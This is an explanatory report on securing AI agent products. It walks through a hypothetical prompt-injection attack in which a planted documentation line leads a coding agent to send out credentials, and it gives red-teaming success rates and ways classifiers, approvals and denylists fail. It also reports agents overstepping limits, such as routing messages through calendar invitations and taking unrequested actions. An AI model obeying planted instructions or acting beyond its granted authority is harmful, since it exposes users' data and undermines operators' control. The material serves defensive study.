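# The security of autonomous AI agent products: how it develops, what competition does to it, and who sets the standards

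## What is an AI agent product, and what does it mean to secure one?

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that uses tools to carry out a multi-step task with little human direction. A person gives it a goal, and the agent chooses the steps. It opens files, runs programs or sends messages, checks the results, and continues until it finishes or needs help. Companies sell agents for many kinds of work. A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, reads and edits software, runs commands and installs packages. A workflow agent acts in business systems such as email, customer records or payments, and often starts in response to an event, such as an incoming invoice, rather than a person's request.

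The access that makes agents useful also makes them dangerous. Securing an agent means limiting the harm it can do, whether the cause is an attacker, a careless user or the model's own error. In March 2026 the Frontier Model Forum (2026), a non-profit that AI companies support, called this field "still nascent". By then the search company Perplexity was already running agents for millions of users and thousands of enterprises, according to *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

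### The parts of an agent

"Agent" has no settled definition, but the working definitions include the same parts. The *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) from NIST, the US standards agency, describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools. Engineers now usually call the scaffolding a harness. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) defines a harness as the software and configuration through which a model receives context, proposes actions, uses tools and keeps track of its work.

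The model only produces text. When a coding agent "runs the tests", the model writes a request to run them. The harness reads the request, checks it against the permissions, runs the command and adds the output to the text that the model reads next. The model then writes another request, and the loop repeats. Memory is mostly text that the harness saves and loads in later sessions. Tools are whatever the harness can call on the model's behalf, from a file editor to a payment system. Many of them connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that Anthropic published in 2024. All of this runs in an environment, which may be a laptop, a server or a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits which files and network addresses the agent can reach).

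Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to file the receipts from a business trip. The agent reads each photo, picks out the amount and the vendor, chooses a category and submits the claim through the company's system. If the system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may ask whether it should look up the expense policy before trying again. The harness might include a rule that the agent never submits anything without the user's confirmation.

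Coding agents and workflow agents pose different risks. A developer can read the commands that a coding agent proposes, and can usually undo a bad edit from the project's history. A clerk whose agent pays invoices is less able to judge its steps, and a payment is usually hard to reverse. But a coding agent can run almost any command, often on a machine where a developer keeps passwords and keys, so it can access and do far more than a workflow agent with three tools.

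How much the human still checks matters as much as the type of product. Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, sort coding tools into six levels, from autocomplete up to agents that start maintenance work on their own. They see two security thresholds on that scale. At the first, the tool begins to run commands instead of proposing them, so a flaw can affect the developer's machine. At the second, the human stops approving steps and reviews only the finished result, so a flaw can reach shared systems before anyone has checked the work. The same product can fall on either side of both thresholds, depending on its settings.

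### Prompt injection, step by step

Prompt injection is an attack that gets the model to treat text the agent reads, such as a web page or a code file, as an instruction. The attack is direct when the text is in the user's prompt, and indirect when it is hidden in material the agent fetches while working.

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an attack in which a visitor types a command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by making the database treat the visitor's text only as data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that language models have no equivalent protection. A model receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens (fragments of words) and predicts the next one, and nothing inside the model separates the developer's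 instructions from other people's text. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that an outsider can trick into using privileges the outsider lacks, and he thinks developers may never be able to remove the weakness entirely.

A hypothetical example shows how an attack works. A developer at an online shop asks a coding agent to fix a bug that puts the wrong date on invoices.

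1. The harness gives the model the request, the project's standing instructions and a list of files. The developer's machine also holds a credential, a key that opens the shop's customer database, and it has an ordinary network connection.
2. The model asks to read the files that deal with dates. One of them is a documentation page from an outside contributor, who has slipped in a line telling coding agents to send the credentials file to a certain web address before they run any tests, "for diagnostics".
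3. The harness adds the page to the model's context. The planted line now sits in the same stream of text as the developer's request.
4. The model treats the line as part of the project's routine and requests a command that opens the credentials file.
5. It requests a second command, which sends the contents to the address.
6. The attacker picks up the key and copies the customer database. Meanwhile the agent fixes the dates, and the developer sees a finished job.

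The shop could have stopped this attack at almost any point. A reviewer could have rejected the contributor's page, or a classifier (a smaller model trained to spot attacks) could have flagged it before it reached the main model. The main model might have ignored the planted line, since AI developers train models to do that. The harness might have asked the developer to approve both commands, which helps if the developer reads them. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved roughly 93% of such prompts. Most commands are harmless, so that figure doesn't by itself show that users were careless, but Anthropic also found that people paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them.

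Other safeguards work even if no one notices the trick. If the agent works in a sandbox that does not contain the credentials file, the theft ends at step 4. If a network rule permits only a short list of addresses, it ends at step 5. If the key is stolen anyway, the thief gains little at step 6 if it opens only a test database or expires within the hour. With good logs, the shop could at least see that the key was stolen and cancel it.

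### Two kinds of control

The missing file and the network rule are deterministic controls, which ordinary code enforces regardless of the model's output. The classifier and the model's training are probabilistic controls, which stop some bad actions but not all. A tired person clicking "approve" has much the same effect.

The difference matters because attackers can try again. Suppose a filter catches 99 planted instructions out of 100. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts gets through at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, but an attacker can learn from the failures. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that vendors advertise products that catch "95% of attacks", which is a failing grade in web security. Filtering is even harder in software projects because, as Jha and colleagues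 point out, legitimate documentation is full of instructions, such as the commands for installing a package. They find that most proposed defences for coding agents still rely on a model's judgement.

Deterministic controls have a weakness too, because they enforce a rule only as written. A company that allows traffic to a useful website also allows everything a program can do there, perhaps including uploads to a stranger's account. Anthropic had to close this kind of gap in one of its own products. Strict rules also make agents less useful. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) gives the industry's position that deterministic controls alone may not strike the right balance and that developers may add probabilistic ones.

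An old principle, least privilege, guides the choice of rules. It means that a program gets only the access its current task needs, so an agent correcting a date would not get access to the customer database. The principle also applies within a single tool. Anthropic (2026) said in a submission to NIST that an agent that reads email may not need to read all of it, and one that makes payments may not need to be able to pay every recipient. Least privilege is harder to apply to a general-purpose agent, because nobody knows its next task in advance. David C relays a stricter version, in which a model processing text from some party should have its privileges reduced to what that party would have, so an agent reading a stranger's email could do only what the stranger is allowed to do.

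Willison offers a quicker test, which is whether an agent has all three capabilities in what he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The shop's agent had all three, in the key, the contributor's page and the network connection, and removing any one of them would have prevented the theft. The test covers only data theft, though, and other harms don't require all three capabilities. An agent with no network connection could still follow a planted instruction to delete files or write a weakness into the shop's code. Some popular products are also hard to build without all three. An email assistant, for example, would be much less useful if it couldn't read mail from strangers or couldn't send mail.

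### Attacks, unauthorised actions and crime

An outsider caused the harm in the shop's case, but agents also do harm that nobody asked for. A control incident occurs when an agent breaks the limits set for it by taking significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take. Anthropic gives the example of an agent without email access that finds it can pass on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. Another of its examples is closer to an ordinary misunderstanding. A user tells an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a certain person, meaning only the emails that fit both descriptions, but the agent deletes both sets.

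Existing security rules fit such cases poorly. The US federal definition of a security incident depends on whether an act was "without lawful authority", and an agent that uses access its user granted arguably has authority. Microsoft made the same objection, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026).

A good sandbox protects against both attackers and an agent that oversteps on its own, because it limits what the agent can reach, whatever the cause. A classifier that looks for planted instructions helps only against attackers who plant them. The two problems also need different responses. An attack on a product in use calls for a report to the maker, a patch and a warning to customers. But a control incident may happen while a company is still training or testing a model, before there are customers to warn, and then the rules for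 the company's own laboratory apply.

Criminals also use agents as tools, for instance to break into networks. NIST left this use out of its inquiry into agent security, and the Frontier Model Forum treats it as a separate problem. It affects the security of agent products mainly when the criminal's target is somebody else's agent.

### Who controls what

No single party could have applied every safeguard in the shop's case.

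| Party | What it controls | In the shop's case |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, and the model's resistance to planted instructions | Whether the model ignores the planted line |
| Product maker | The harness, the sandbox and the default permissions | Whether the agent can open the credentials file and reach any address |
| Tool provider | What a connected tool does and what it returns | Whether the code-hosting service marks text from outsiders |
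| Business customer | Which data, credentials and networks staff may connect; the logs | Whether a live database key sits on a developer's machine |
| User | The task, the tools switched on, the approvals | Whether anyone reads the command before approving it |

One company may fill several of these roles. Anthropic, for example, develops the model, makes the product and created the protocol that connects many of the tools. But a model developer does not know which keys a customer will leave within the agent's reach, and the customer cannot retrain the model. A tool provider can change a remotely hosted tool after the customer has approved it. Users can also combine tools that are each safe alone into a lethal trifecta, and Willison argues that vendors cannot protect them when they do. After a theft, each party can point to a safeguard that another party left out. The product maker has the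 most influence over an ordinary user's safety because it chooses what the agent can access by default.

### Signs of maturity

Security maturity is how far practice has moved from ad hoc fixes to defined, measured and externally checked routines. An outsider can look for four signs of it.

Safe defaults are the easiest to see. A new product starts with narrow access, and the user has to widen it on purpose. David C credits better defaults, adopted after a decade of breaches, with making SQL injection rare on websites. It is not always obvious which default is safe. In 2026, Willison noted in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that Anthropic had made "auto mode" the default for several Claude Code plans. In that mode, a classifier approves commands in place of the user. This replaces a human check with a probabilistic one, which may well be an improvement if the user has been approving commands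 without reading them.

A mature company also has a routine for finding and fixing flaws, including a channel for outsiders to report them. Anthropic describes several reports about Claude Code that it received this way between mid-2025 and January 2026, and the fixes that followed. A company that looks harder for flaws will find more, so counts of reported flaws are hard to interpret as evidence of how secure a product is.

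Published tests are a further sign, provided that they cover the whole agent. Most security testing examines only the model. But as Anthropic told NIST, a model that follows a planted instruction does little damage in a tight sandbox and may do a great deal if it can reach stored credentials. A customer therefore can't judge the likely damage from the model's test scores alone.

Finally, securing an agent product includes having someone other than the seller verify its security. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that companies use their own methods to test their agents' resistance to prompt injection, and that nobody independently verifies the results.

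### What a standard is

A standard is a published set of practices or specifications that people can use to build and check a product. It is voluntary if no law requires companies to follow it. In May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) and agencies from four allied countries issued voluntary guidance of this sort on adopting agents. As the agent company TinyFish quotes it, the guidance's lead directive is that organisations should expect unexpected behaviour until "security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature".

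A de facto standard is one that companies adopt because everyone else has. MCP became one within months of its release, without any formal standards process. It mainly specifies how agents connect to tools and leaves much of the security to whoever uses it. A legally required standard is one that a statute or regulator imposes, and companies that ignore it can be penalized.

The categories overlap. In *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), Crowell & Moring told clients to anticipate growing compliance expectations after the May guidance and to start building records they could defend. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that there was not yet a shared baseline for what "secure enough" looks like for agents connected to a user's accounts and data.

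## How do the safeguards in agent products work, and how well do they hold in tests?

The safeguards in the shop example act at different points, from the model's training to the sandbox around the agent. Some experimental designs also block any action the agent doesn't have explicit permission to take. Researchers have tested all of these safeguards, but they have rarely tested two of them on the same tasks.

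### Training the model to rank instructions

Developers train models to rank instructions by their source, a scheme called an instruction hierarchy. The developer's standing instructions come first and the user's requests second. Text that arrives through a tool, such as a web page or an email, counts as information and carries no authority. This scheme adds no prompts or delays for the user, and it works in every product built on the model.

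But the model follows the ranking only as a learned tendency, and it still receives everything as one stream of text. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) cites a study that recorded attack success rates of up to 84% against commercial coding editors. The same weakness affects rules that users write in plain language, such as the instruction files that Claude Code and Cursor read at the start of a session. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) points out that only the model enforces those rules, so an attack that influences the model can also weaken its compliance with them.

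The best public evidence on trained resistance comes from a red-teaming competition, in which outsiders attack a system for prize money. The security company Gray Swan ran it with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies, and CAISI, the AI standards centre at NIST, helped with the analysis. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes 41 scenarios, each with a harmless task, a place where the attacker could put text, and a harmful action the attacker tried to make the agent take. In one, the user asks for a summary of urgent emails, and the attacker wants the agent to mark a contract deadline as read. In nearly all the scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent also hid what it had done from the user.

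The 464 contestants made 271,588 attempts to attack 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3% of the time. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports at least one successful attack on every model. Attacks succeeded most often against agents that called business and household tools (4.82%), followed by agents that operated a screen (3.13%) and coding agents (2.51%). An earlier and larger contest, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, collected 1.8 million attacks on 22 models, and more than 60,000 of them succeeded.

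A company can't use these rates to predict how often attacks on its own agents will succeed. Dziemian and colleagues treat them as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because the contestants could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that real attackers usually lack. The test didn't cover attacks that unfold over several turns or most harmful actions that the agent openly reported.

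A model's general ability only weakly predicted its resistance to attacks (a correlation of −0.31, which could easily be chance). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a hard science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Training choices seem to matter more, so buyers can't assume that a more capable model is safer. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44–81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of the sampled attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5.

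Newer models resist prompt injection better. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cites an attack success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios. On a Gray Swan test that allowed 15 attempts, the rate was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that, among its agent safety tests, Opus 5 improved most on injection resistance. Zero out of 129 is a good result, but the true rate could be above zero. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, a true rate as high as 2.3% would still produce no successes about one time in twenty, and attackers don't choose their methods at random.

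Few developers publish enough test results for readers to compare their safeguards. In the spring of 2026, the news site VentureBeat found that Anthropic gave prompt injection results for four kinds of agent use, while OpenAI gave one score, which covered known attacks on a single kind of use. Google published no such results for its Gemini 3 models. Some companies now bring in outside testers before release. For example, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes Gray Swan's prompt injection test.

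### Why a low rate can still be unsafe

The earlier calculation, in which an attack with a 1% chance of success has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts, applies to models as well as filters. At Opus 4.5's rate of 0.5%, the chance of at least one success is 39% after 100 attempts and about 87% after 400. An attacker who can email an agent all day can easily make 400 attempts.

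According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 document on Claude Opus 4.6 reported that attacks on an agent operating a screen succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached 86% by the tenth. The most likely explanation is that attacks succeeded quickly in some scenarios and almost never in others. In a constrained coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts. A calculation that assumes independent attempts can therefore overstate the danger in a particular setting, but a single-attempt rate can badly understate it.

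Attackers can also spread their attempts over many agents. Suppose 10,000 agents read a web page with a planted instruction, and one in 200 follows it. The attacker then controls 50 agents, although each user faced a risk of only 0.5%.

### Classifiers

A classifier can check text before the main model reads it, or check the actions the main model proposes. Developers can update a classifier without retraining the main model, so they can respond sooner to a new kind of attack.

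How much this helps depends on the classifier and what surrounds it. Anthropic tested its browser agent with an automated attacker that adapted its methods and had 100 attempts per environment. With model training alone, 8.0% of attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded. An older set of safeguards around the model lowered that only to 7.6%, and an improved set to 1.4%. The older Sonnet 4 with the improved set had a rate of 2.0%, far better than Opus 4.5 without it. Knowing only that a product "has safeguards" therefore tells a customer very little about how well it resists attacks. Even with added safeguards, the attack success rate against the screen-operating agent built on Opus 4.6 was 57.1% after 200 attempts.

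Safeguards also burden users with false alarms. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, describes a monitor called Agent-Sentry that combines a classifier, fixed rules and a reviewing model. It stopped 94.3% of otherwise successful injections and let 95.1% of legitimate runs through, so it interfered with about one legitimate run in twenty. A company that processes thousands of invoices would need staff to deal with the interrupted runs, and a developer might switch the monitor off.

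### Approval by people

Wang and colleagues examined 21 agent products in April 2026 and found that 15 prompt the user to approve individual actions at run time. Approval lets users stop anything they notice and understand, including mistakes that involve no attacker, but it doesn't protect them from a command that looks ordinary and does something else.

Asking for approval also takes up the user's attention. A single request to reorganise a program's login code can produce dozens of prompts, one for each edit and command. Users may stop reading them, a tendency called approval fatigue. There is little measured evidence of it in agents. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved 93% of prompts in real use, and that their attention fell as prompts accumulated. Wang and colleagues rely on an analogy with web browsers, whose users clicked through more than 90% of one kind of security warning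 without reading it. None of these figures measures how often people approve a harmful command, which a company would need to know before relying on approval prompts.

Products reduce the number of approval prompts by letting users click "always allow" or grant permission for a whole session. Each of these approvals widens what the agent may do, and Wang and colleagues found no principled way in these products to narrow it again. A permission granted for one task in March may still apply to a different task in June.

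### Approval by software

Software can also approve an agent's actions. The simplest way is a denylist, which lists commands the agent may not run. A denylist is ordinary code, so it counts as a deterministic control, but it blocks only what its author thought of. Rashidi reports on a study of 1,709 denylists from public code, which found that 69.0% to 98.6% were fragile, depending on the type of weakness.

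Claude Code's Auto Mode uses a model instead. It lets the agent read and edit files within the project, and sends shell commands (text commands to the operating system) to a two-stage classifier. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the output of tools, so it doesn't read any text planted there. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's own estimate that Auto Mode misses 17% of real cases in which an agent goes beyond what the user wanted.

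Wu and colleagues think that reading the command is the wrong test. The command `make clean` deletes temporary files in one project and could delete the source code in another, because a file in the project decides what it does. Their system, CAPER, runs each command first and judges the result:

1. The agent proposes a shell command. CAPER saves a snapshot of the container, the isolated environment in which the agent works.
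2. It runs the command there with the network switched off and records what the command does. The agent doesn't see the output yet.
3. It condenses the record into a short report of the consequences, such as changed files, passwords read and attempted connections.
4. A separate model compares the report with the user's task.
5. If that model allows the command, CAPER keeps the changes and gives the agent the output. Otherwise it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why, so that the agent can try a safer way.

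Wu and colleagues tested this on two sets of tasks. SABER has 682 tasks in which a careless or hijacked agent causes a specific harm. Some contain planted instructions, some make mistakes easy, and in others the user asks for something that turns out to be dangerous. YoloFS-Ext has 102 tasks in which a tool with an innocent name destroys a file, and 102 "safe twins" in which the same tool is harmless.

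| Approval method | Harm, SABER | Task completed safely, SABER | Harm, YoloFS-Ext | Task completed safely, YoloFS-Ext |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 57.4% | 71.6% | 17.6% |
| Claude Code Auto Mode | 14.8% | 44.0% | 62.7% | 7.8% |
| CAPER | 6.7% | 48.6% | 7.8% | 60.8% |

Wu and colleagues ran Auto Mode with models from companies other than Anthropic, as both the agent and the classifier, so the Auto Mode row doesn't describe the product as Anthropic sells it. But they also put CAPER inside Claude Code with the same models, and harm on YoloFS-Ext fell from 62.7% to 6.9%.

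CAPER blocked 1.0% of the safe twins when its approving model saw a report of the effects. It blocked 61.8% when the model saw the conversation but no report, and just as many when the model had to predict the effects. A strict approver can keep harm low without observing effects, but it also blocks most legitimate work.

With CAPER, agents safely completed 48.6% of SABER tasks, nearly nine percentage points fewer than with no approval, partly because they declined or stopped to ask more often. Approval took a median of 3.2 seconds. Neither set of tasks included an attacker who knew about CAPER and tried to fool it. The method also depends on undoing actions, and an agent can't unsend an email or take back a payment, so CAPER suits coding agents much better than workflow agents.

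### Sandboxes

The operating system or a separate program enforces a sandbox's limits on files and network addresses, so the limits hold even when the model has mistaken a planted instruction for a genuine one and the user has approved it.

Sandboxes differ in strength. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compares five products of three types. A container shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with its host machine, so a serious flaw in that kernel may let code escape the sandbox. A microVM is a small virtual computer with its own kernel. A userspace kernel is a program that stands in for the real kernel and handles most requests itself.

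A sandbox's type alone doesn't determine how secure it is. Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted how many of 14 kernel features linked to past security flaws were reachable from inside each sandbox. The userspace kernel exposed 5 and the container 11. The three microVMs exposed 7, 11 and 12, so one exposed more than the container. A reachable feature isn't necessarily exploitable, and the count covers only one aspect of isolation. Security also depends on updates. The makers of the underlying software usually had fixes ready when they disclosed a flaw, but some sandbox products ran versions more than a year old.

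Even a perfect sandbox does not prevent harm inside it. A coding agent must be able to change the project's code, so it can also damage that code or plant a weakness in it. For a workflow agent, the harm usually happens outside the sandbox. If the agent has legitimate access to the payment system, isolating the computer it runs on does not stop it from paying the wrong account.

The main drawback of these safeguards for users is interruption. OpenAI's Codex turns the network off by default, and Claude Code's sandbox admits only approved domains, so a task that needs a new package may stop until someone permits the download. Aider, another coding tool, has no sandbox and so avoids these interruptions. The computing overhead looks manageable. One isolation system that Rashidi describes added less than 30% to the running time of most requests, and another saved and restored an agent's state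 in a few milliseconds.

### Capability systems and CaMeL

In most agents, the harness acts with the user's full privileges, so the model can get a file opened just by naming it. A capability system also requires a capability, which is a token that permits a certain kind of action on a certain resource. Ordinary code holds the token where the model can't create or alter it, so injected text can make the model output a request for an action but can't supply the token.

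Researchers at Google DeepMind published the best-known design for agents, CaMeL, in March 2025. Willison (2025) welcomed it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, after seeing very little progress for two and a half years. CaMeL builds on his earlier idea of splitting an agent into two models, one that can act and one that reads untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, describes how CaMeL works. Suppose a user asks a workflow agent to send the March report to the address in Dana's last email.

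1. A privileged model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python: fetch Dana's last email, find the address, fetch the report, send it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. To find the address, the interpreter hands the email to a quarantined model, which has no tools. That model returns a value, and the interpreter stores it. The privileged model never sees the email.
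4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with the people who may read it. The address carries a tag showing that it came from an email, and the report carries a list of permitted readers.
5. Before the report goes out, a policy written in code checks the tags on everything involved and allows or refuses the call. As TechSpot describes it, the system can also ask the user to confirm.

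A planted line in Dana's email can't add a step, because the privileged model wrote the program before anyone opened the email. It could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, and with only the two-model split, the report would then go there. The tags prevent this because the attacker isn't on the report's list of readers.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a mathematical analysis, shows that CaMeL's tags don't protect every plan if they follow only the data. If a program chooses between two steps based on an untrusted value, the choice can reveal information even if no tagged value moves. A stricter mode of CaMeL tags such choices as well. A more basic limit is that some tasks can't be planned until the agent has read the untrusted material. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) identifies these as a class of task that the two-model design can't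 solve. They include much coding work, such as setting up a project by following the instructions in its documentation.

Tests show that CaMeL can block most attacks but can also make an agent less useful. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports attack success rates between 0.0% and 6.4% for CaMeL and a related defence, DRIFT, with recent models. Against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, 50.4% of a standard set of attacks succeeded. When *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with its policy checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but its usefulness collapsed. With the checks off, one model let through 138 of 141 attacks of one kind. The paper also proposes a rival system and claims it achieves near-perfect security without the loss of usefulness, so an independent comparison would help.

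The loss comes from more than CaMeL's engineering. In 2025, eleven researchers from companies and universities including IBM, Google and ETH Zurich published several secure designs for agents, which Willison (2025) summarised in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. All of them prevent the agent from taking on arbitrary tasks, but customers often buy a general-purpose agent because it can take on such tasks.

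### CapScope

CapScope, built by Bouras and colleagues, applies capabilities to coding agents without requiring a complete plan in advance. It relies on a job being divided among several agents, as it is in many coding products. In the evaluation, an orchestrator assigned the work, a runner ran the tests, a patcher edited the code and a verifier reran the tests.

1. Before any agent opens a file, a model sees the user's request and the names of the project's files, but not their contents. It predicts which files and commands the task will need.
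2. Ordinary code checks the prediction and turns it into a ceiling, the most that any agent may do during this task. The ceiling stays outside the models' context, and nothing that they read later can raise it.
3. When the orchestrator hands over part of the job, it asks for permissions on behalf of the receiving agent. The harness grants those that fit under the ceiling and drops the rest.
4. Before every tool call, the harness checks whether the agent making the call holds a permission for that action on that file or command. If not, it blocks the call and tells the agent so.

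Bouras and colleagues give the example of a job to repair failing login tests. An attacker plants a message in the test output saying that a signing key has changed and that a new one, which the attacker controls, should be written into the source code. The key is in an ordinary source file, so a denylist would not block the change. A policy for the whole task must allow changes to the source code so that the repair can be made. But the runner, which reads the message, has permission only to read and run the tests, so the harness will refuse if it requests the key change.

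Bouras and colleagues used five small Python projects with one bug each. In each run, they planted an instruction in one of five places: the project's README, the instruction file for agents, a skill file (a reusable set of instructions), a comment in the source code, or the test output. They compared four methods of granting permission and ran each combination of project, location and permission method three times, for a total of 300 runs, or 75 per method.

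| Authorisation | Planted action carried out | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full privileges for every agent | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| Fixed denylist | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy for the task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope, separate permissions for each agent | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The denylist made almost no difference, because the planted actions were things developers do every day. CapScope's advantage came from its harness rather than from a more sceptical model. An agent tried to carry out the planted action in 34 of its 75 runs, and the harness stopped it in all but three of those. All three failures began in the instruction file for agents. Bouras and colleagues attribute such failures to permissions that were too broad for the subtask, or to planted text that influenced which permissions an agent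 received within the ceiling.

Agents completed 68 repairs with CapScope, compared with 72 under full privileges. The average run took more than twice as long, partly because blocked agents kept trying, and five runs hit the 15-minute limit. In a product, a user could end these repeated attempts by rejecting the first suspicious request, but that would bring back some of the approval prompts that people stop reading.

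This test was small and used one model. Three failures in 75 runs are compatible with a true failure rate of about 1% to 11%, and five short bug fixes are little evidence of how CapScope would perform on a long job where nobody can predict which files the agent will need. CapScope also isn't designed to keep secrets. An agent with permission to read one file and write another can move data between them, and a permitted test command can run any code in the project. Bouras and colleagues therefore recommend using a sandbox as well.

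Products have adopted little of this so far. Wang and colleagues examined 21 products and found that 16 had scope settings, which let a user choose the folders or services an agent can reach. None offered labels for how far data can be trusted, the category closest to CaMeL's tags. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to users finding the concept hard to grasp, though in CaMeL the interpreter assigns the tags, not the user.

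### Isolation and access control, tested apart

Existing research doesn't show whether a sandbox or a capability system would protect a company better, or whether it needs both. Rashidi's survey, from July 2026, sorts 39 papers on the security of agents' actions into 17 categories. Five papers propose ways to isolate agents and six propose ways to control their permissions, but none of the eleven tests its method on a benchmark shared with the other group. Each reports success against attacks that its own authors devised. One permission system, for example, reduced attackers' success rate from 74.6% to 0% under a strict policy, but nobody has run a sandbox against the same attacks.

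None of the eleven tested against the weaknesses found in the 1,709 denylists either, though Rashidi thinks those weaknesses would make a natural test. CapScope and CAPER, which aren't in either group, go a little further in their tests. CapScope compares four permission schemes on identical tasks, but doesn't compare itself with a sandbox. CAPER compares itself with six other systems, none of which is a capability system.

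Rashidi also notes that all of these mechanisms depend on a person or model that can competently decide what the agent may do. Wang and colleagues cite a system in which a model wrote the rules and identified only 71% of the ones needed. In two runs of CapScope's test, the preflight prediction left out a permission that the repair required, and both repairs failed.

Permissions also don't determine whether an agent should take every action they allow. Rashidi describes an experiment, part of a set of roughly 7,500 runs, in which coding agents received harmless tasks. Claude Code took no unrequested actions when the request stated what it was authorised to do, but took them in 17.1% of runs when the researchers removed that statement. No attacker was involved, and the agent's existing permissions allowed each action.

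## Does security arrive with the product or after it?

Most of the isolation technology in agent products is older than the agents. Anthropic points out that the sandboxing tools it builds on had withstood well-resourced attackers long before AI agents existed. A company can therefore largely choose when to add a sandbox to its product, because it doesn't have to wait for someone to invent one.

### Claude Code, month by month

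Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for public safety information about 30 agent products for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, and Claude Code was the only one for which they could fill in every safety field. Its security may not be typical, since a company that publishes this much probably also spends more on security than most.

| Milestone for Claude Code | Date | Months after first release |
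|---|---|---|
| First release | 24 February 2025 | 0 |
| General release | 22 May 2025 | 3 |
| Outsiders begin reporting the flaws Anthropic describes | Mid-2025 | About 4 |
| First built-in sandbox, optional | 20 October 2025 | 8 |
| Agent-level safety evaluation in print | By 31 December 2025 | 10 or fewer |
| Sandbox on by default | Not by July 2026 | More than 16 |

When Claude Code launched, it could read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic calls this the simplest possible defence, and chose it because most users were developers who could judge a command. Approval fatigue appeared within weeks, so the company knew about the weakness for roughly seven months before it released the sandbox.

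When the sandbox did come out, it also made the product more pleasant to use. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use, because the agent no longer had to ask before running commands that couldn't reach anything important. That probably made the sandbox easier to justify than a safeguard that only slows people down.

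The sandbox was a research preview that users had to switch on, and it was still optional in the summer of 2026. According to Anthropic's July documentation, users can enable it for all their projects, and administrators can impose it on a whole organisation. If the sandbox can't start because a component is missing or the operating system doesn't support it, Claude Code by default runs the commands without it. The built-in version Anthropic offered in June didn't support native Windows, and it covered the commands Claude runs but not everything else in a session.

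An internal exercise at Anthropic shows the risk of leaving the sandbox optional. In February 2026 a security researcher there emailed an employee a ready-made prompt that looked like a colleague's request for help. Its setup steps included an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The employee pasted the prompt into Claude Code. In 25 runs, Claude sent the credentials 24 times. Neither a classifier nor the model's training had much basis for catching the attack, because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network traffic would have stopped it. Claude Code's optional sandbox denies network access by default, so a user who had switched it on would at least have had to approve the unfamiliar address.

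### Products with isolation from the start

Anthropic released Claude Code on the web, a version that runs on Anthropic's servers, on the same day as the optional sandbox. It ran every session in an isolated environment from the beginning. The credentials for the user's code repository never enter that environment. A separate program checks each request, for example that the agent is sending changes only to its assigned branch, and then attaches the real credential.

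Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, also started out isolated, although it runs on the customer's own computer. Its first version ran inside a full virtual machine that could see one folder chosen by the user and almost nothing else. Anthropic reasoned that an office worker can't be expected to assess a shell command, so the isolation couldn't depend on the user's judgement.

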